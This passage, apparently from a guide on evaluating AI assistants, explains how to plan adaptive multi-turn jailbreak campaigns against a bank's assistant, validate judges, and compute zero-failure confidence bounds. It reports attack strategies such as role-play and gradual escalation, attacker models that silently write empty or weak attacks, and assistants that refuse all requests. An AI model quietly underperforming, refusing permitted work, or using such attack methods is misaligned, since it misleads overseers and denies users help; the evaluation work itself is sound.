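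The best strategy also depends on the target. The five strategies in Cisco's study had similar average success rates across all 15 models, from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But each strategy's success rate differed by 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models. The bank can't tell beforehand which strategy will work best against its assistant, so it needs to try several.

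An attacker that chooses freely may not produce this variety. Most of the plans that Varshney and colleagues' program generated were some form of role-play. In their test of an in-car assistant, Negi and colleagues forced more variety with two rules. Their program dropped a strategy for the rest of the conversation once it had caused the failure it was designed to find, and it limited how often a strategy could run twice in a row. It found 2.96 times as many types of failure per conversation as a simulated driver without adversarial strategies. Dropping successful strategies works well for finding faults, but the bank's campaigns end at the first severe failure, so the bank has to create variety between campaigns.

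Testers also need a method for varying the users, or they will keep inventing people like themselves. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI companions, which act as friends or partners. They listed 23 attributes of a user, such as age, mood and financial situation, with 170 possible values. For each of 13 types of harm, a model selected the relevant attributes and a program combined their values, giving a total of 39,000 candidate users. After removing contradictory users, such as a married schoolchild, they drew 100 at random for each type of harm. They then wrote a companion and a situation to match each user, for a total of 1,300 settings.

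The bank can use a smaller version of this. Combining five starting strategies with three types of customer gives 15 campaigns per scenario. The bank can also vary whether the attacker moves towards the forbidden request early, midway or late in the conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026), a fixed test set, also covers different numbers of turns more evenly than earlier sets did. If the bank rotates the three paces across its 40 scenarios, each strategy gets 120 campaigns, and each customer type and each pace gets 200.

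The rate the bank reports depends on this mix. If one strategy succeeded in 5% of its campaigns and the other four never succeeded, the overall rate would be only 1%. The bank should write the mix into its plan and report the number of campaigns per strategy. It can't conclude much from finer breakdowns. In Cisco's study, most combinations of a model and a harm category had just five attacks, so a single success changed the rate for that combination by 20 percentage points.

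Horal and colleagues' planner first probes each target, then favours the attacks and goals that look most promising. This finds failures efficiently, but the mix of attacks depends on the early results, which makes the overall failure rate hard to interpret. The bank could use such a planner on its practice scenarios, then keep the mix fixed for the main test.

### Depth or breadth

The bank could also split its 7,200 turns into 1,200 campaigns of six turns or 300 campaigns of 24. Shorter campaigns would give it more trials, but each trial would be an easier test.

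If the aim is only to collect failures, short conversations can produce more of them per message. Liao and colleagues ran their settings separately at four lengths, with ten models playing the companion. The average failure rate was 9.80% at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. At those rates, 700 messages would produce about 69 failures if used for one-turn conversations and 28 if used for seven-turn conversations. But single messages could not have shown how most of the failed seven-turn conversations would go wrong, because 84% of them first failed after the opening reply, and 16% first failed in the last two turns.

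In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, where the targets rarely failed, a test that stopped after one attempt would have missed 105 of the 108 successes. The targets kept no memory between attempts, so these figures show the value of persistence across separate sessions, not what a longer conversation would achieve.

The saved records also show when the successes came, across all three targets:

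| Attempts allowed | Contests won, out of 945 | New wins per added attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 35 | 16 |
| 5 | 48 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 85 | 7.4 |
| 15 | 108 | 4.6 |

The second and third attempts produced the most successes, but some attacks were still succeeding when the test stopped. Jain and colleagues chose the limit of 15 because of the computation required, so it doesn't show that the targets had become safe by then.

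Extra turns add little if the attacker can't use them. Owiredu-Ashley's judges scored every reply from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance. In the 11 conversations without a success, scores varied early on and settled at 1 or 2 by turns six to ten. The average score for each of the three models was flat or falling after the second turn. Either the models resisted more as the attack continued, or the attacker, which was trained on single messages, had no new approaches left. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it ran only one conversation per combination of goal and model. Still, the pattern is a reason for testers to plot scores by turn before running longer campaigns.

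The bank should first set the turn limit, based on how long it expects a real attacker to persist. It can then run a pilot on the practice scenarios. If attacks still succeed in the last few turns, twelve may be too few. The bank should then choose the number of campaigns based on the failure rate it wants to rule out. It should spend any leftover money on new scenarios before adding campaigns to the old ones, since campaigns on one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the budget won't cover twelve turns, the bank should lower the limit to six and say in its claim that it tested attacks of up to six turns.

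Time is unlikely to be the obstacle. The 945 contests took about 104 hours, or 28 seconds for each attempt and reply. At that speed, the bank's 7,200 turns would take 57 hours if run one after another, and far less in parallel.

### Repeating an adaptive test

An advantage of fixed prompts is that anyone can repeat the test exactly. An adaptive attacker writes new messages each time, and its supplier may change the underlying model between tests, so critics can fairly ask how anyone could check the result.

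Recording the random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, answers part of this objection. Tava fixed the seeds for training and sampling, along with the code version and configuration, because repeated runs can otherwise differ. Fixing seeds works best when testers run the models on their own machines. But one seed gives only one sample of what the attacker might do. Tava's three training runs used the same recipe with different seeds, and the share of training attacks that succeeded ranged from 17.3% to 33.5% across the runs. To find out how much luck contributed, testers need several seeds and should report all of them.

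Freezing the attacker matters more than fixing its seeds. The testers should save the exact model, its instructions, its settings and its list of strategies, so that someone else can run the same attacker against the same target. They can do this if they hold the model's weights, but with a commercial model they depend on the supplier, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers can change models and default settings over time. The bank may have to choose between the strongest attacker available and one it can still run next year. It could run most campaigns with a frozen model and a smaller set with the strongest one, reporting the two sets separately.

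Saved transcripts let other people examine each failure and try to reproduce it, though a replay may not give the same result. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the model each had originally beaten, the attacks worked again 74% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69% for GPT-5.4 and 44% for Claude Opus 4.6. A failure that doesn't recur on the first replay may still be real, so testers should replay it several times. In a conversation, the target may also reply differently at turn two, so that the recorded third message no longer fits. Testers can avoid this by restoring the original conversation up to the turn before the failure and asking for only the next reply.

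Saved transcripts also make it possible to rescore a test. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 attempts, while the revised paper gives 7.9% to 16.8%. Under a broader definition of failure, the same 945 contests contain 152 failures instead of 108.

If a claim is about a rate, repeated tests should produce the same share of successful campaigns, within the limits of chance, but the individual conversations don't have to recur. For each target, Jain and colleagues ran one set of contests in three batches of 30, with newly written attacks each time. The attacker won 9, 10 and 9 contests against GPT-5.4; 18, 20 and 20 against Gemini; and 6, 8 and 10 against Opus.

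## Checking that the test would have caught a failure

If all 600 of the bank's campaigns end without a severe failure, the bank has to rule out a broken test before crediting the assistant. The attacking model may have refused to attack, or its messages may never have reached the assistant. The judge may have missed failures. The assistant may also refuse everybody, including customers who ask about their own accounts. The bank can check for each of these faults, and should do most of the checking before the main test, while it can still fix the procedure.

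### Attackers that don't attack

*ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a program for long attack conversations, reports two ways Llama-3.3-70B failed as the attacker. Sometimes the model refused openly and ignored the required format, so the program could not read its output and the attack stopped. At other times it followed the format but wrote a message with no attack in it. The second problem is more dangerous for a zero-failure result because the log looks like a long, normal exchange. Rewording the attacker's instructions made these empty attacks less common, but not rare enough to use Llama in the main experiments, which used only Qwen-3 models as attackers.

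A model can also hold back when it has to attack itself. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), sessions of the target that knew the purpose of the exercise either refused to write attacks or wrote poor ones without saying so. But they were good at explaining why an earlier attack had failed. In the most successful setup, the target diagnosed the failures and a separate attacker wrote the attacks.

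Refusals by the attacker can also distort comparisons between targets. In Owiredu-Ashley's main experiment, all three attacker refusals came in conversations with Gemini, possibly because Gemini's own refusals triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. Gemini therefore faced fewer real attacks than the other two models.

To check for this, the bank can have a person or a second model read the attacker's messages, without the replies or verdicts, and mark whether each campaign contains a real attempt. The plan lets the bank replace a campaign that a refusal ended, but a campaign of pleasantries runs to turn twelve and stays in the count. If 150 of the 600 campaigns contained no real attempt, the bank would have evidence from only 450, and its upper bound would rise from 0.50% to 0.66%. The bank should report both bounds.

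### Messages that never arrive

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models try to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server, 100 times each. Erdem wrote in an early draft that Claude Sonnet 4 had often refused on safety grounds. The full logs showed that all 91 supposed refusals, out of 1,135 calls to the model, were errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. Claude was the attacker here, but the same mistake is possible with a target, because a program that treats an error message as a reply will record a successful defence.

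Content filters cause a similar confusion. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, looks for refusals in the agent's text and in the provider's metadata, which shows when a filter stepped in. A search of the text alone could miss a response that the filter had emptied.

The bank then has to work out whose filter blocked the message. A block by one of the assistant's filters is a legitimate defence, but if the attacking model's supplier blocked it, the attacker in effect refused. The simplest check is to number every message and match the attacker's log with the assistant's. Each message should have either a reply or a recorded block by one of the assistant's filters, and the bank should investigate any that has neither.

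### Rules, models and people as judges

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges. One of the researchers had labelled the replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
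| GPT-4o, with four different prompts | 7 to 16 | 8 to 24 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 35 | 45 |

A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels on 95% of these replies. OpenAI Moderation agreed on 92% and caught 13 of the 48 successful attacks. When failures are rare, testers can therefore learn almost nothing from overall agreement about whether a judge can find them, and they should ask for its sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, instead.

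Rules take little compute and produce the same result every time, but they can't detect meaning. The phrase matcher counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", which can easily occur in a harmful answer. Rules work much better for checking facts in a database. The bank can write a program to check whether an account changed during a campaign, or whether a tool fetched another customer's data.

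Model judges can interpret a conversation, but their verdicts depend on the prompt and the cutoff. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. A strict enough cutoff can reduce a low rate to zero even if the target model hasn't changed.

Some models rarely label a reply as compliance when used as judges. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), models sorted replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance in 900 replies from one target, whereas a larger reference judge found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals. Llama labelled 96 of the 128 as evasion, probably because many attacks framed the harmful content as fiction or history, and the scoring instructions associated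 those styles with evasion.

Bin Safi recommends printing how many replies the judge put in each category, which is free. If the compliance category is empty and there are 180 evasions, testers know to read the evasions. The bank could add a "borderline" verdict to its own judge and have a person read every campaign that receives it.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether harmful code would work, yet accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. The bank's reviewers have an easier job because they can look up the account. At five minutes each, reading all 600 transcripts would take 50 hours, which is reasonable for a test the bank intends to rely on. In larger tests, people may have to focus on flagged and borderline cases.

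Testers also can't assume that a judge will do well in their study because it did well in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the attack, the target and the topic. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged, so the data exclude any failures that judge missed, and the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

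### Single replies and whole conversations

In the conversation about the neighbour's salary, the assistant's last reply only confirmed a date. A judge given only that reply could not identify whose salary it concerned. Judging replies in isolation also causes false alarms. OpenAI Moderation, which was given only the replies, wrongly flagged 34 from one model. Thirty-two of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

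Owiredu-Ashley's three judges scored one reply at a time but also received the attacker's goal and the conversation so far. Pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a refusal was flat or polite, which hardly matters for a zero-failure claim. All three judges agreed on the four attacks that counted as successes. However, an attack needed at least two votes to count, so their agreement doesn't show how many successes two of the judges missed.

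The alternative is a single verdict on the finished conversation. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether customer-service agents follow their companies' policies, and its judge can answer pass, fail or inconclusive. Without the third option, the judge would have to guess in unclear cases, and a guess of "pass" would hide the uncertainty. However, the judge sees only the messages, not the account records.

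The bank needs both methods. Scoring each reply in context lets the bank end a campaign at the first failure, and then reading the whole transcript alongside the account records may catch failures the scoring missed. The bank shouldn't count an inconclusive campaign as a pass until a person has resolved it.

### FAR.AI's validation of its judge

In July 2026, FAR.AI published an unusually detailed check of its own judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The judge combined three automated scorers, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One rated how fully a reply complied with the harmful request, another how relevant it was, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the reply passed all three thresholds.

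Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed often, and the researchers chose about half of those 400 from replies the judge had flagged. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely failed. A second person labelled a fifth of the replies, and agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

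The judge missed 74 of the 260 successes that people found, or 28.5%, and raised only 10 false alarms on the other 340 replies. In the attacks on GPT-5.5, it missed all five successes and wrongly flagged two other replies.

Reviewers then rechecked the 84 replies on which the judge and the labeller disagreed, without knowing the judge's verdict or the original label. They confirmed 58 of the 74 misses and decided that the other 16, including all five against GPT-5.5, were not successful attacks. They also decided that two of the ten supposed false alarms were real successes.

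| | First labels | After blind relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| False alarms | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 successes missed | 5 of 5 | none left to miss |

Relabelling removed the most alarming result, but it also left no confirmed successful attack on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The judge's sensitivity is therefore unknown for these two models, which were the hardest to break and are the kind most likely to produce a zero-failure result. The reviewers also rechecked only the cases where the judge and the first labeller disagreed. This could make the judge look better but not worse, because it could not uncover successful attacks that both had missed.

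The way the researchers chose the sample matters even more. After relabelling, 188 of the 194 flagged replies from Grok and Gemini were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones, so the judge caught about 76% of the real successes in the sample. But the judge had flagged nearly half of these replies. If it had flagged only one in ten of all the replies from which the sample came, the same proportions would mean that it caught about 28% of real successes. Researchers who balance a sample by the judge's own verdicts need to reweight it before estimating sensitivity.

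Requiring a reply to pass three thresholds keeps false alarms low but makes misses more likely. This is sensible for an organisation that mainly wants to be sure the jailbreaks it announces are real. It is a problem for a claim that there were no jailbreaks, because misses can make that claim look true when it is false. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if the judge found success on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. With a sensitivity of 76% and evenly spread misses, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge counted.

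### Correcting the bound for missed failures

If testers know how many failures their judge misses, they can allow for it. Let p be the true failure rate per campaign and s the judge's sensitivity. The judge correctly flags a failure in a share s × p of campaigns. When it flags nothing, the ordinary calculation gives an upper bound U on the rate of flags, so

s × p ≤ U, and therefore p ≤ U / s

False alarms could only add flags, so leaving them out of the calculation does not make the bound too low. The bank's uncorrected bound is 0.50%. If its judge catches 80% of failures, the corrected bound is 0.50% / 0.8, or 0.625%. The test then rules out failure rates above one campaign in 160, instead of one in 200.

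The bank can only estimate s, however. Suppose it gives the judge 100 transcripts of known failures, mixed with harmless ones, and the judge catches 80. The true sensitivity might be lower than 80%, so the bank should use a lower confidence limit for s. Both this limit and the bound on the rate of flags could be wrong. To keep 95% confidence overall, the bank can split the 5% chance of error equally between them and calculate each at 97.5%.

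| Known failures caught | Lower limit for s | Bound on the rate of flags | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.61% | 0.87% |
| 20 of 25 | 0.59 | 0.61% | 1.03% |

The judge caught 80% of the known failures in both checks, but only the larger check supports the bank's claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Preparing another 75 known failures may take less work than running hundreds more campaigns.

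This correction works only if the known failures resemble the ones that the test might produce. Suppose the judge caught every disclosure but never noticed an unauthorised change to an account. A set of known failures with four disclosures for every account change would give s = 0.8, but the test would put no upper limit on the rate of such changes. FAR.AI's judge missed a third of successful attacks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, so a single average can hide large differences. The bank should measure sensitivity separately for each kind of severe failure and include subtle cases, such as a confirmed guess.

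Reading a random sample of the campaigns that the judge passed is worthwhile but can't replace this check. If people read 100 of them and find no failures, up to about 3% of the passed campaigns could still contain one.

### Positive controls and planted faults

The correction deals only with the judge. A positive control, which is a target known to fail, tests the attacker, the connection and the judge together. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a zero-failure result without knowing how often the same procedure succeeds against such a target. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost none report the success rate against them.

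One run against a control is not enough. Erdem's server had three known weaknesses, and the share of runs that exploited all three ranged from 25% for a small Qwen model to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Qwen model stopped early in 52 of its 100 runs because it marked the job as finished. A tester who ran it once would probably have seen an incomplete attack, even though all three weaknesses were present. With ten runs, there would still be about a 6% chance that none exploited all three.

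The control also mustn't be too easy to break. An assistant with no rules will fail against almost any attacker, so success against it shows little more than that the test setup works. It is better to plant one fault in a copy of the real assistant. The bank could make one copy that confirms guesses, another that trusts anyone who claims to be a relative, and a third with a tool that doesn't check who owns an account. It would then run its attacker and judge against each copy, without telling the reviewers which ones are faulty.

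Lin and colleagues' experiment shows how much the results can vary. Their program, AdaT², first talks with an agent to collect the policy conditions the agent mentions, often when explaining a refusal. It then writes tests for requests on either side of each condition, such as one from a customer who has proved their identity and one from a customer who hasn't. When the researchers used these tests to look for faults planted in the agents' policies, they found all eight in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. An earlier program, AgentEval, found five in the airline agent and two in the retail agent, though with fewer than a third as many tests.

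Four of the faulty retail agents would therefore have passed. The procedure found all eight faults planted in the airline agent, but if those faults were a random sample of possible faults, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a procedure that finds only 69% of faults in general. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because people tend to plant faults they can imagine.

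For these reasons, the bank shouldn't use the share of planted faults it finds as s in the formula. That share measures how often the whole procedure discovers a faulty assistant, whereas s is the chance that the judge notices a failure that has already happened. Planted faults are mainly useful for improving the test. If the attacker never exploits the faulty tool, the bank can add a scenario that uses it. It should then test the revised procedure with new faults, because the revisions were designed to catch the old ones.

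### Assistants that refuse everything

An assistant that refuses every request will never disclose an account. Its zero failures are real, but customers can't use such an assistant. The bank would soon have to make it more permissive, and the test result would no longer apply.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a Safety Index for AI models on 1 December, explains that the index also tests harmless requests because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals were rewarded. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Both sets of requests concern the same types of harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* similarly pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them.

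The index leaves out data privacy because the right answer depends so much on context, so the bank can't simply reuse the index's requests. At the bank, for example, the assistant should tell an account holder when their salary arrives but refuse to tell a neighbour. For each of its 40 scenarios, the bank can write ten legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, such as an account holder asking for their own salary date. It should report the share of these 400 requests that the assistant completes, and report the failure rate separately, since a combined score could hide a poor result on either.

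The judge must check that the assistant completed the task, not just that it didn't refuse. Stanford AIMS Lab's version of *OR-Bench*, one of the tests that the index adapts, checks for refusal phrases, so a polite but useless reply can count as an answer. The bank knows the correct salary date, so it can compare the reply with that.

Harmless requests can also reveal faults in the connection if the bank sends them by the same route as the attacks and spreads them throughout the test. If the assistant stops answering account holders halfway through, a server may have failed or a filter may have changed, so the results of attacks sent around that time are also in doubt. The bank should set a minimum completion rate for the harmless requests in its plan, for example 95%. If the assistant falls short and the engineers relax its rules, the bank has to run all 600 campaigns again.

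## Calculating the bound from zero failures

If the bank's test passes these checks and all 600 campaigns end without a severe failure, the bank can calculate how high the assistant's failure rate could still be. The simplest calculation assumes that the judge misses no severe failures and that the campaigns are independent. Campaigns on the same scenario are related, and allowing for that will raise the figure.

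### The exact bound

Let p be the chance that a campaign ends in a severe failure. It ends without one with probability 1 − p, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so

chance of no failure in n campaigns = (1 − p)^n

An assistant that fails in 1% of campaigns has a 0.24% chance of getting through 600 of them without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.5% the chance is 4.9%, and at 0.1% it is 55%. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a level that the testers chose beforehand, which statisticians call α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Setting the chance equal to α and solving for p gives

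(1 − p)^n = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For the bank, 1 − 0.05^(1/600) is 0.00498, which rounds to the 0.50% used earlier.

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small medical trials, where often no patient has the side effect that doctors are worried about. They warn against concluding from that result that a treatment is harmless. The formula is the zero-failure case of an exact interval for proportions that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

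The bound holds for the average failure rate across the bank's mix of campaigns, even if some campaigns are more likely to fail than others. For a given average, unequal chances make zero failures slightly less likely. If one campaign can't fail and another fails 2% of the time, the chance that both pass is 98%, compared with 98.01% for two campaigns that each fail 1% of the time.

When a test finds no failures, only the upper limit is informative, because the test can't rule out a rate of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) used Clopper and Pearson's method to bound a model's chance of producing harmful output. At one randomness setting, no harmful samples appeared, and the lower limit was zero. At another, four appeared, and the limits rose sharply. One failure in 600 would raise the bank's upper limit from 0.50% to 0.79%, and two would raise it to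 1.05%, above the 1% in the bank's claim.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which allots half of the 5% error to each end. For 0 failures in 600, the upper end of that interval is 0.61%. Both this figure and the one-sided bound are correct, but the bank should say which one it uses.

### The rule of three

A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 then gives −np ≈ −3.00, so

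p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from that article. The standard contrast agent that radiologists inject causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the standard one.

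The rule is conservative because it always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula. For 10 trials it gives 30% instead of 25.9%, for 30 trials it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, and for the bank's 600 trials both figures round to 0.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 trials. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim zero deaths or even zero complications for their operations. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

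### Why ordinary error bars disappear

Many AI evaluations calculate error bars with a different formula. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The interval would be the same after only three campaigns. The formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and identical results have no variation. It also relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. That approximation is poor when failures are very rare. Resampling the data, another common method, gives the same interval, because any sample drawn from 600 passes contains only passes.

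*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) noted that the common approximations for confidence intervals don't work when a medical study has no adverse events, and that such studies often omitted the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual interval is also unreliable in small AI evaluations that do have failures. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates. With 100 questions per set, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

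Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a better approximation, and consider the exact interval generally too wide. But the exact bound is better for a zero-failure claim. The one-sided Wilson bound for 0 failures in 600 is 0.45%, and an assistant with exactly that failure rate would have a 6.7% chance of finishing the test without a failure, more than the 5% that the bank accepts.

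### How many campaigns a claim needs

The same equation, solved for n, gives the number of trials that testers have to complete without a failure:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, and ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. For the bank, 29,956 campaigns of twelve turns would take about four months if run one after another. The campaigns can run in parallel, but reading every transcript at five minutes each would still take about 2,500 hours.

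A small test is enough to show an improvement when the original failure rate is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

A good assistant is also more likely to fail at least once in a longer test. An assistant that fails in 0.1% of campaigns, a tenth of the bank's 1% target, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 campaigns and a 45% chance in 600. The bank should therefore decide before testing whether one failure will block the release.

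Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, 2024) use the formula to design a test for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. To support a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, they need 600 under-age faces (rounded up from 597.6). But they choose the software's age threshold after seeing the results, setting it just high enough to catch every under-age face. They acknowledge that this could make the software look more reliable than it is. The bank would have the same problem if its engineers adjusted a filter until it blocked every attack in 600 recorded campaigns and then applied the formula to those campaigns.

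### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, whatever an assistant's true failure rate, at least 95% of tests run this way will give a bound at or above it. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 0.50%, although Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly read confidence intervals this way.

The difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 banks each run 600 campaigns. At 900 of them, the assistant's true failure rate is 0.6%, and at the other 100 it never fails. An assistant with the 0.6% rate has a 2.7% chance of showing no failures in 600 campaigns, so about 24 of the 900 banks will see none, along with all 100 banks whose assistants never fail. Only about 24 of the 1,000 banks will report a bound that is too low, well within the promised 5%. But about 124 banks will see no failures, so if one of them is picked at random,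 the chance that its assistant's true rate is above 0.50% is about one in five.

If most of the banks had started with excellent assistants, the chance would be far below 5%. A bank can't tell from the 600 campaigns which situation it is in, so anyone who wants the probability that an assistant is safe needs other information.

### Starting from a prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, the bank first states its belief about the failure rate explicitly, as a probability distribution called a prior, and then updates it with the test results. The Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient choice of prior. It acts roughly as though the bank had already seen *a* failures and *b* passes. To update it, the bank adds the new failures to *a* and the new passes to *b*, so after 600 passes and no failures, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + 600).

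Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for people who want to assume little, and it puts more weight on rates close to 0% or 100%. The bank may also have relevant evidence from earlier tests. If the same attacker caused severe failures in 3 of 100 campaigns against the assistant's previous release, and the bank gives those campaigns full weight, its prior is Beta(3, 97).

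| Prior | Expected failure rate after 0 of 600 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.08% | 0.32% |
| Previous release, Beta(3, 97) | 0.43% | 0.90% |

Here, given the prior, the failure rate does have a 95% chance of being below the upper limit. The uniform prior gives almost the same limit as the exact bound, but the other two priors give quite different ones. The engineers might object that they have fixed the faults in the previous release. The bank could then give the old campaigns less weight, but somebody would have to judge how much less.

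Winkler and colleagues argue that a prior meant to be neutral isn't neutral when there are no failures, because the standard choices give different results. The uniform and Jeffreys priors each put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent. For that example they prefer a prior centred on the old agent's known risk, which lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from assuming that the new agent probably resembles the old one.

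This is a good reason to use all the available evidence, but it also lets an owner choose a prior that makes the result look better. The bank should therefore report the exact bound first, because it needs no prior. If the bank adds a Bayesian figure, it should fix the prior in the test plan and also report the result under at least one less favourable prior.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious upper limit can mislead anyone who uses it as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. The bound made the disorder look less likely because it overstated the chance of a false positive. The bank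 would make a similar mistake if it treated 0.50% as this release's actual failure rate and then concluded that a later release that fails in 0.4% of campaigns was an improvement.

### Weighing one failure rate against another

A bound considers one failure rate at a time. Kaur instead asks how much more probable a clean result is with an acceptably safe model than with an unsafe one. If their failure rates are p_safe and p_unsafe, the answer is the likelihood ratio

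[(1 − p_safe) / (1 − p_unsafe)]^n

Multiplying the initial odds that the model is safe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. Kaur usually assumes that the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, because safety reports often claim an improvement of that size. For a list of 520 independent prompts, the calculation gives:

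| Rates compared | Chance that the unsafe model has no failures | Chance that the safe model has none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.30 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 |

Someone who began with even odds between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% should now be about 93% sure of the lower rate. If they began with even odds between 0.01% and 0.005%, they should be only 51% sure, so they have learned almost nothing from the test. Kaur calls the chance in the second column the false-certification probability, because it is how often an unsafe model would pass. For a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000, this probability is still 81% with 2,100 prompts and 37% with 10,000.

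The ratio also depends on the safe rate. If the unsafe rate is 1%, a model that fails 0.1% of the time is 111 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as the unsafe model, but one that fails 0.9% of the time is only 1.7 times as likely. A report that describes a clean result as "strong evidence of safety" therefore has to state both rates. If the test is too small, the evidence is weak even when the safe rate is very low. For example, a model that never fails is only 1.05 times as likely to pass 520 prompts as one that fails on one in 10,000.

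The required ratio depends on the initial odds and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a ratio of 100. If the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. These numbers are about three times those in the earlier table at 95% confidence.

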